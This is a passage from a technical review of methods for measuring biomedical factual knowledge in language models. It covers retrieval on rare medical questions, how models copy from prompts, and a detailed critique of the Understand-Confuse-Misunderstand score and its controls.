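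Rare names cause another problem for dense retrieval. Many share a common word with other names and differ only in a small part. *RPDR* (2026) reports that dense retrievers then match mainly on that word, such as "John" in a person's name. Disease names are often built the same way, so a search for a rare type of adenoma might return passages about adenomas in general.

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured how hard each entity is to find. They took pairs of entities that Wikidata links, such as a church and its architectural style, and used one entity's Wikipedia paragraph to search for the other's among 800 paragraphs. An entity's score is the share of searches for it that rank its paragraph in the top 50. The widely used retriever Contriever averaged about 11%, compared with about 6% for random ranking.

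These searches are much harder than ordinary questions, so the low score doesn't mean that Contriever usually fails in practice. Taghavi and colleagues also define blind spots by how hard entities are to find, not by how rarely texts mention them. Adding Wikipedia text about hard-to-find entities to the documents improved the rankings of all eight retrievers they tested. In medicine, however, a rare disease may have no reference article to add.

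Retrievers can also inherit a language model's favorite answers. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, studied eight retrievers, six of them built on masked models. For each LAMA fact, they wrote two sentences that differed only in the object and measured which one the retriever scored higher. They then computed how strongly the underlying model preferred one object in an ordinary cloze prompt:

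preference = log P(known object | prompt) − log P(other object | prompt)

If the model gives "pain" a probability of 40% and "rash" 5%, the preference for "pain" is log 8, or about 2.1. In all eight retrievers, a stronger preference for an object correlated with a larger advantage for the sentence containing it, with coefficients between 0.21 and 0.52. Even when that sentence expressed the wrong relation, the correlations were between 0.13 and 0.30.

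On LAMA this bias is often useful, since the known object is the true one and the other is usually false. But the team also tested questions with several correct answers, and the retrievers still favored the one the model preferred. For a disease with several treatments, such a retriever might mostly return passages about the best-known treatment. The experiments used short template sentences and one-token answers, so the size of the effect on real medical articles is uncertain.

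### Retrieval on rare medical questions

Most recent tests of retrieval in medicine use models that generate text. Li and colleagues made true/false questions from UMLS triples and found lower accuracy on types of terms that rarely appear in PubMed. They tried retrieval as a remedy. With a word-matching search, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 84.75% to 96.5% overall and from 64% to 99% on true statements.

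Those gains overstate what retrieval would do for a real question, because the search ran over the same collection of facts the team used to make the questions. Every true statement has a matching sentence in the collection, and the team checked that no false statement does. A program that looked up each statement would score close to 100%. Even so, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fell from 56% to 34.5% because it accepted almost every statement as true. Li and colleagues report the gains only for the whole set, so it's unclear whether the rarest terms gained the most.

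With ordinary medical questions and more realistic sources, the gains almost disappear. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten question sets, using four search methods and four collections of text, from PubMed abstracts to Yahoo Answers. Retrieval usually changed the scores by no more than 1 or 2 points, and sometimes lowered them. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.8% accuracy without retrieval and 80.9% with PubMed abstracts.

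Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is models' poor use of the passages. The type of question may matter as much, because exam questions mostly cover standard knowledge that a model has often seen in training. The largest gains came on BioASQ, a set of expert-written questions based on PubMed articles, where PubMed abstracts raised Llama 3.1 8B's ROUGE-L score from 21.65 to 27.43. This fits the idea that retrieval helps most when the answer is in the collection and the model hasn't already learned it, but the study did not separate rare from common facts.

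The best evidence on rare cases comes from *When Cases Get Rare* by Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who collected 53,617 published case reports of unusual patients. They picked recent reports with few citations, assuming the cases were still rare. One language model turned each report into a question about what to do next, and another changed details such as the patient's age and the wording of medical terms. Physicians checked the results and kept 639 questions.

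GPT-5.2 answered 56% of questions correctly on its own and about 82% with five retrieved reports. Three medical models scored between 37% and 42% without retrieval, and MedGemma, the weakest of them, improved considerably with it. Most of the 15 search methods ranked the right report first less than half the time. A dense retriever did best, perhaps because the reworded questions share fewer words with the original reports, which makes word matching less effective.

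The 26-point gain is impressive, but two features of the test may inflate it. The collection always contains the report behind each question, whereas a doctor with an unusual patient may find that nobody has published a similar case. GPT-5.2 also wrote the original questions and judged the answers, including its own. Physicians agreed with 93 of 100 sampled judgments, so biased grading is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

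The models still made many errors when Lee and colleagues gave them the exact report behind the question. For the strongest general models, more than 40% of these errors came from doing a different task from the one asked, such as adding treatments that the report did not call for. Medical models more often failed to find the answer in the report.

A model can also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the passage. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested models on passages that contradicted facts they had memorized. Whether the models followed the passage depended on the model, the wording of the question, and how common the topic was. The effect of how common the topic was varied between models, so a passage about a rare disease may affect one model's answer more than another's.

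## Telling knowledge from copying

BioBERT named a correct symptom more often when a hospital note came before the question, but every note mentioned a correct answer, so the model could have copied it. To measure what the model had learned about the disease, researchers have to rule out copying from the note.

### Why accuracy stops working

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, measured how strongly BERT tends to copy words from the prompt. They took LAMA questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly and put one misleading word in front of each. When "Birds can ___" became "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT's top answer changed from "fly" to "talk".

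On many-to-many relations, adding a randomly chosen word made BERT miss 27% of the questions it had got right. Adding a word that was the correct answer for a different subject made it miss 55%, and adding a wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly made it miss 59%. The last figure was still 44% when twenty short neutral sentences separated the word from the question. Hospital notes contain many words of the second kind, because a symptom that is wrong for one disease is usually correct for another.

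Deleting the answer from a passage does not fully separate knowledge from copying. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* put Wikipedia paragraphs before LAMA questions, which raised the larger BERT's accuracy from 30.4% to 41.4%. With the answer hidden wherever it appeared in the paragraph, accuracy was still 35.7%. The paragraphs added 21.2 points on questions where BERT could work out the hidden word from the rest of the text, and 7.0 points on the others.

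In *Context Variance Evaluation*, Yao and colleagues accept that models copy from a passage, but expect a model that has learned about the disease to treat the passage's correct symptoms differently from its wrong ones. They therefore measure how the ranking changes as the passage grows.

### Four rank changes

Each new segment of a passage brings in one new symptom. The rank change of an answer is

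RC = rank after adding the segment − rank before adding it

A negative number means the answer moved up. The team calculates this number for the target object, the newly added symptom, and the other symptoms already in the passage, averaging the correct and wrong ones separately. In their example, they add a segment mentioning nasal stuffiness to a note about a nasal polyp.

| Answer | Role | Rank before | Rank after | Rank change |
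|---|---|---|---|---|
| discolored nasal discharge | target | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| nasal stuffiness | newly added | 20 | 2 | −18 |
| postnasal drip | correct, already in the passage | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| sick feeling in the chest | wrong, already in the passage | 3 | 10 | +7 |
| heartburn | wrong, already in the passage | 5 | 6 | +1 |

The two wrong symptoms have an average rank change of +4, which is the pattern the team expects from a model that has learned about nasal polyps. But a model could also produce this pattern by grouping words about noses, since the disease's name contains "nasal".

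### What happened to the ranks

In *Extracting Biomedical Factual Knowledge Using Pretrained Language Model*, Yao, Cao and colleagues (2022) averaged these rank changes for the seven models in their health-record study before devising a score. The table shows BioBERT's results.

| Answers | When the new symptom is correct | When the new symptom is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target | −2.07 | +1.04 |
| Newly added symptom | −12.69 | −6.05 |
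| Correct symptoms in the passage | −5.63 | +1.06 |
| Wrong symptoms in the passage | +0.23 | −2.02 |

The signs are the same for all seven models. Yao and colleagues conclude that a model uses its knowledge to group a new correct symptom with the other correct ones and a new wrong symptom with the other wrong ones.

The best evidence for knowledge is in the second row. The added symptom rises whether or not it is correct, which the team attributes to copying, but it rises about twice as far when it is correct. If BioBERT only copied, correct and incorrect symptoms should rise by similar amounts.

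But the difference may not come from knowledge of the disease. Correct symptoms may be more common words, such as "fever" and "cough", which models tend to favor whatever the question. General BERT, without extra medical training, also raised correct symptoms 4.6 places further than wrong ones, compared with 6.6 for BioBERT. Hiding the disease's name, as in the prompt-bias test, would show how much of the gap remains when the model cannot use the disease. Neither of the team's studies reports this control.

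The changes in the target's rank are weaker evidence. A wrong symptom that overtakes the target pushes it down one place, so a fall of 1.04 is unsurprising. The rise of 2.07 may partly reflect how the team calculated the average, because the symptom added in the first segment is the target itself, and the team's printed examples label this step as adding a correct symptom.

These first steps could explain most of the rise if the averages include them. The longest passages had seven segments, so first steps would make up at least a seventh of the steps that add a correct symptom. If the target rose by 12.69 places in its first step, as correct symptoms did on average, the first steps alone would produce an average rise of at least 1.8 places.

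The other two rows may have a similar explanation. Correct symptoms rise when the added symptom is correct, and wrong ones rise when it is wrong. This would happen automatically if each group's average included the added symptom, which rises sharply because the model copies it.

### The Understand-Confuse-Misunderstand score

*Context Variance Evaluation* turns the target's rank changes into a score called UCM, which consists of three shares that add up to one:

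- Understand is the share of cases in which the target moves up.
- Confuse is the share in which its rank stays the same.
- Misunderstand is the share in which it moves down.

Acc@k can only label a fact as known or unknown. Yao and colleagues wanted a third category, for facts a model has learned incorrectly, because false medical knowledge can do more harm than missing knowledge.

They also used passages from intensive care notes, research articles and outpatient notes, and made three artificial versions of each, so that the score would not depend on one text. The five symptoms nearest the target in the nasal polyp note show how the versions differ.

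- The names-only version deletes everything except the symptoms and keeps their order: heartburn, sick feeling, discolored nasal discharge, postnasal drip, nasal stuffiness.
- The sorted version puts the target first and the others in the order in which they joined the passage: discolored nasal discharge, sick feeling, postnasal drip, heartburn, nasal stuffiness.
- The random version starts with the target and inserts the other symptoms in random order at random positions.

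The artificial versions are meant to separate medical knowledge from the ability to process ordinary sentences. Names-only passages gave results similar to those from the real text, and sorting the names made little difference. The random versions gave unstable results.

The team tested 12 models. Four were the smaller and larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The other eight had further training on biomedical text: BioBERT, ClinicalBERT, three versions of RoBERTa and three of BlueBERT.

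### Scoring one note by hand

In the health-record study, Yao and colleagues list the ranks for a note about a viral disease and present them as a sign that the model has relevant knowledge. In the table, rank 0 is the top answer and 25 means the answer was not in the top 25. The last column applies the later UCM rule to these ranks, a calculation Yao and colleagues did not make.

| Text before the question | New symptom | Target's rank | Rank change | UCM label |
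|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 25 | | |
| First segment | the target itself | 0 | −25 | |
| Second segment added | correct | 6 | +6 | Misunderstand |
| Third segment added | correct | 7 | +1 | Misunderstand |
| Fourth segment added | wrong | 5 | −2 | Understand |
| Fifth segment added | wrong | 5 | 0 | Confuse |
| Sixth segment added | correct | 5 | 0 | Confuse |
| Seventh segment added | wrong | 5 | 0 | Confuse |

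Three of the six steps after the first add another correct symptom, and these give no Understand, one Confuse and two Misunderstand. The six steps together give one Understand, three Confuse and two Misunderstand. The only Understand comes when the new symptom is wrong, which is when the team expects a knowledgeable model to lower the target.

The model's answers were better than these labels suggest. The three new correct symptoms ranked 0, 4 and 0 when they were added to the passage, while the three wrong ones stayed outside the top 25. A model that copied every symptom would not have ranked the two groups so differently. The score does not reflect these ranks because it depends only on the target.

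The later score also counts a correct answer as an error when another correct answer displaces it. The second segment's symptom moved to first place, so the target had to fall. Yao and colleagues call such a fall reasonable in the health-record study, but the later score labels it Misunderstand. However, the target fell six places, and the printed ranks do not show whether the other five answers that overtook it were also correct.

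Yao and colleagues criticize Acc@k because other correct symptoms can fill a model's top k places and leave out the target. UCM also ranks the target against those symptoms, which is a serious problem for a score intended for relations with many correct answers. Removing the other correct answers from the ranking, as LAMA does, before calculating the rank change would avoid this.

A model with perfect knowledge would also score badly. It would rank every correct symptom above every wrong one before seeing the passage, so the passage could only change the target's rank among the correct symptoms. A target already in first place could never score Understand, and if it stayed there at every step, the model would score 100% Confuse.

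The health-record study's second example, about a streptococcal infection, shows a milder version of this. The target moved from rank 2 to rank 1, the model's second answer, when the passage gained a correct symptom. The next three steps count as Confuse, although the target stayed at rank 1.

### Following a wrong symptom instead

The team also tested whether the score measures copying. For each passage, they found the wrong symptom nearest the target, cut the text into segments around it instead, and calculated its UCM. In the nasal polyp note, the segments now center on the sick feeling in the chest, and the discolored discharge becomes an ordinary correct symptom. If a model only copied, its scores for the wrong symptom should resemble its scores for the target.

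The table gives Understand / Confuse / Misunderstand in percent. The last column subtracts the wrong symptom's Understand score from the target's.

| Model | Target | Wrong symptom | Gap in Understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 20.5 / 73.0 / 6.0 | 2.6 / 92.0 / 4.9 | 17.9 |
| BioBERT | 32.0 / 58.4 / 9.5 | 10.3 / 72.0 / 17.5 | 21.7 |
| ClinicalBERT | 37.0 / 56.0 / 6.1 | 7.0 / 79.0 / 13.4 | 30.0 |
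| RoBERTa, smaller | 23.0 / 67.0 / 9.9 | 5.5 / 83.0 / 11.0 | 17.5 |
| RoBERTa, smaller, + PubMed | 30.1 / 58.3 / 11.5 | 10.9 / 72.0 / 16.8 | 19.2 |
| RoBERTa, smaller, + PubMed + MIMIC-III | 33.5 / 55.0 / 11.2 | 10.7 / 77.0 / 12.0 | 22.8 |
| BlueBERT, smaller, PubMed | 38.3 / 55.4 / 6.2 | 2.6 / 89.0 / 8.5 | 35.7 |
| BlueBERT, smaller, PubMed + MIMIC-III | 40.7 / 55.9 / 3.3 | 2.5 / 89.0 / 7.8 | 38.2 |
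| BERT, larger | 19.9 / 75.0 / 4.5 | 2.6 / 90.0 / 4.7 | 17.3 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 32.5 / 61.4 / 6.1 | 4.7 / 86.0 / 11.3 | 27.8 |
| RoBERTa, larger, + PubMed + MIMIC-III | 34.6 / 55.6 / 9.7 | 6.3 / 82.0 / 11.3 | 28.3 |
| BlueBERT, larger, PubMed + MIMIC-III | 38.8 / 50.4 / 10.8 | 5.3 / 85.0 / 9.5 | 33.5 |

Yao and colleagues describe the models' behavior in the two conditions as "almost completely opposite" and conclude that the models understand the facts and do not just copy. In all 12 models, the target did rise more often than it fell, and the wrong symptom fell more often than it rose.

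But "opposite" is too strong. For BioBERT, the opposite of the target's result would be a wrong symptom that fell about 32% of the time and rose about 10%. The wrong symptom did rise 10% of the time, but it fell only 17.5% of the time. Misunderstand increased in ten models, by less than two points in four of them, and decreased in the smaller BERT and the larger BlueBERT. In every model, the biggest change besides the drop in Understand was the increase in Confuse, which means the wrong symptom usually did not move.

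The gap in Understand is more useful than either score alone, for the same reason that selectivity is more useful than a probe's accuracy. The gap was about 17 to 18 points for both BERT models and the smaller RoBERTa, and larger for every biomedical model. Further training on PubMed raised the smaller RoBERTa's gap from 17.5 to 19.2, and adding MIMIC-III raised it to 22.8. This supports the team's view that medical training helps, though the models may also have learned which symptoms are common in general.

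The control also depends on which symptoms the database lists. In the streptococcal example, the model ranked vomiting fairly high. The database does not list vomiting as a symptom, so Yao and colleagues attribute the ranking to the model's lack of knowledge, but vomiting is a known symptom of strep throat in children. Some symptoms that the control counts as wrong may therefore be correct, which would make the gap between right and wrong symptoms look smaller than it is.

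### Medical models and Misunderstand

Seven of the eight biomedical models had a higher Misunderstand score on the target than the general model of the same design and size. For example, BioBERT scored 9.5%, compared with 6.0% for the smaller version of BERT. Taken literally, these scores would mean that medical training gave the models more false beliefs about medicine.

A more likely explanation is that medical training made the models' rankings change more often. The target's rank changed in about 42% of cases for BioBERT and 27% for BERT, but when it changed, it moved up about 77% of the time in both models. BioBERT's Understand and Misunderstand scores are therefore both higher because its rankings change more often. A model can also lower its Misunderstand score by barely responding to the passage.

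Training on clinical notes had a clearer benefit. ClinicalBERT is BioBERT trained further on MIMIC-III, and its target moved up in 86% of the cases where it moved at all. Yao and colleagues report that on the outpatient notes, models trained on MIMIC-III had lower Misunderstand scores than the others, but similar Understand and Confuse scores.

The scores do not support the paper's conclusion that large models are always better. The larger BlueBERT had a lower Understand score than the smaller one trained on the same text (38.8% against 40.7%), and its Misunderstand score was more than three times as high. The larger BERT also scored slightly lower on Understand than the smaller one.

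### The cap at rank 25

The health-record study looked only at each model's top 25 answers and assigned rank 25 to any symptom outside them. A symptom that was outside the top 25 both before and after a new segment therefore has a rank change of zero, even if it moved from 30th to 300th place.

This affects wrong symptoms more than correct ones. In that study, the average rank of wrong symptoms already in the passage was 19.0 for BioBERT and 23.3 for BERT, compared with 13.5 and 18.9 for correct ones. Many wrong symptoms must have been at or near the cap, so they could rise in rank but hardly fall.

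It is unclear whether the later study kept the cap. The lowest-ranked answer in its nasal polyp example is at rank 20, which is consistent with a cap at 25 but does not prove there was one. A cap would explain much of the high Confuse score for wrong symptoms. It would also make the control look weaker than it is, because a wrong symptom capped at rank 25 cannot score Misunderstand, however low a probability the model gives it.

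Splitting Confuse in two would help with or without a cap. The rank change is zero both when a target stays in first place, which suggests that the model has learned the fact, and when a target never enters the top 25, which suggests that the model has not.

### Symptoms the patient does not have

Doctors often list symptoms that a patient does not have, because their absence helps rule out other diseases. The health-record study includes a note that the patient does "not have any fevers". The model ranked fever first for the disease without the note and fifth with it. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model detected the "not" and treated fever as a wrong symptom.

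If so, the score would penalize the model for reading the note correctly. The note is about one patient, but the question asks which symptoms the disease causes in general, so a patient without a fever is no reason to remove fever from the list.

The other examples do not fit this explanation well. In the note about the viral disease, the target appears to be nausea, which the passage also negates ("no nausea"), yet nausea rose from outside the top 25 to first place. The passage about fevers also describes the patient as having very little energy, which may have raised answers such as fatigue above fever. Removing the "not" and rerunning the passage would test the team's explanation.

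Earlier evidence also suggests that masked models often ignore negation. Kassner and Schütze added "not" to LAMA's questions, as in "Birds cannot ___", and compared the answers with the originals. On many-to-many relations, the larger BERT gave the same first answer to both versions in 54% of pairs, and its answer rankings had a correlation of 0.89. Its first answer to "Birds cannot ___" was "fly". They also trained a BERT model from scratch on invented sentences, half of them negated. It memorized the sentences it had seen but did badly on new ones. After fine-tuning on true and false statements, it classified new statements perfectly.

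The names-only passages also provide some indirect evidence about negation. They leave out every "no" and "not", so a symptom the patient denies looks the same as one the patient has. Their results were similar to those from the real notes, so negation probably had little effect on the overall scores, even if it mattered in a few notes.

### Does the method correct for rarity?

Yao and colleagues say that their passages and score make the test better suited to rare relations because, once a passage mentions a symptom, the same rule can score that symptom whether the fact is rare or common.

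The paper does not split its results by frequency, so this argument remains untested. Scoring every fact by the same rule does not remove the effect of frequency. If a model favors common words, "cough" will rise more easily in its ranking than a rare symptom when the passage contains both, and the score will include that difference as if it reflected knowledge.

Testing the claim would require matching diseases by number of listed symptoms, then comparing the gap in Understand between facts with low and high co-occurrence counts.

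### Does it correct for the three biases?

Yao and colleagues also say that their method reduces the three biases Cao and colleagues found in prompt-based tests. These biases come from the wording of the template, the choice of name for the subject, and differences in training text. Yao and colleagues argue for each reduction but do not measure any of them.

On template wording, they argue that the passages vary the input, so a model has to do well in many different settings. But the template after the passage stays the same. If a model does badly with "has symptoms such as", a different passage may not help. Repeating Cao and colleagues' ranking test with several templates per relation would show whether UCM gives a more stable ranking than Acc@k.

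The team maps the names in each passage to UMLS concepts, so "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" would count as the same thing. This helps the program recognize a symptom, but the question still gives the model only one name for the disease. The passages may contain other names, which may make the model less sensitive to the one in the question. Replacing the disease's name in the question with a synonym and comparing the scores would test this.

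The claim about training text is the hardest to accept. The outpatient notes are new to every model, so no model can score well by having memorized the passages. But the team also concludes that the similarity between the passages and a model's training text is "decisive". If so, differences in training text still affect the comparison.

### Other ways to separate the two

Yao and colleagues published the score in a conference volume in June 2023, and no later study seems to have used or criticized it. Newer work on large language models measures knowledge and copying in other ways.

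One approach is to measure what the model can answer alone before showing it any passage. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, ask each question in 20 wordings and collect 100 answers. A series of statistical tests then sorts the model's knowledge of that question into one of five groups:

- consistent and correct, if one answer clearly dominates and it is right
- conflicting but correct, if several answers are about equally common and one of them is right
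- absent, if the answers look like random guesses or most of them are invalid
- conflicting and wrong, if several answers are about equally common and all are wrong
- consistent and wrong, if one wrong answer dominates

They then repeat the procedure with a passage. This separates a firmly wrong answer from a lack of knowledge, as Yao and colleagues intended Misunderstand to do, and avoids treating a stable correct answer as confusion.

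Xiao and colleagues tested nine models on four question sets, two of them medical. Supporting passages increased the share of consistent, correct answers on every set, but the gain was smallest on the 6,212 comparisons of cancer treatments. On that set, passages also slightly increased the share of conflicting but correct answers, and on questions about medical research, they slightly increased the share of cases classed as absent knowledge. Because all the passages contained evidence for the right answer, the gains show that models can use such evidence, but not that the passages helped them recall something they had already learned.

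A model without factual knowledge would provide a baseline for copying. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trains models on anonymized text so that they learn language but few facts. Without a passage, one such model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 3.9 on LAMA, while the same design trained on ordinary text scored 34.7. With passages, the knowledgeless models gave better estimates of their own confidence than ordinary ones.

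Running UCM on a knowledgeless model would show how high a score is possible from the passage alone. A model with random weights would not work as a baseline because it cannot use the passage either. The existing knowledgeless models generate text, so a fair comparison with BioBERT would require a masked model trained on anonymized medical papers.

Another approach is to give a model an incorrect passage. *HealthContradict* reports that a correct passage raised the accuracy of MEDITRON3-8B, a medical language model, from 82.4% to 91.1%, while an incorrect one lowered it to 60.8%. All the biomedical models tested did worse when given both a correct and an incorrect passage than when given none.

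*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) provides a larger set for this kind of test, with 10,932 medical questions and 48,889 pairs of a misleading passage and an answer option. It varies both the false claim and its apparent source, so researchers can check whether a model gives up a correct answer because of the claim or because of the source.

Wrong passages give clearer evidence than notes that always contain the answer, because copying a wrong passage and relying on knowledge lead to different answers. A model that keeps its correct answer cannot have copied it from the passage. A model that changes its answer may have learned the fact and still followed the text, so the test is less informative in that case. The same design would work for masked models and rare diseases, using a passage that lists the symptoms of a different disease, but it would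 be informative only for facts the model can recall without a passage.
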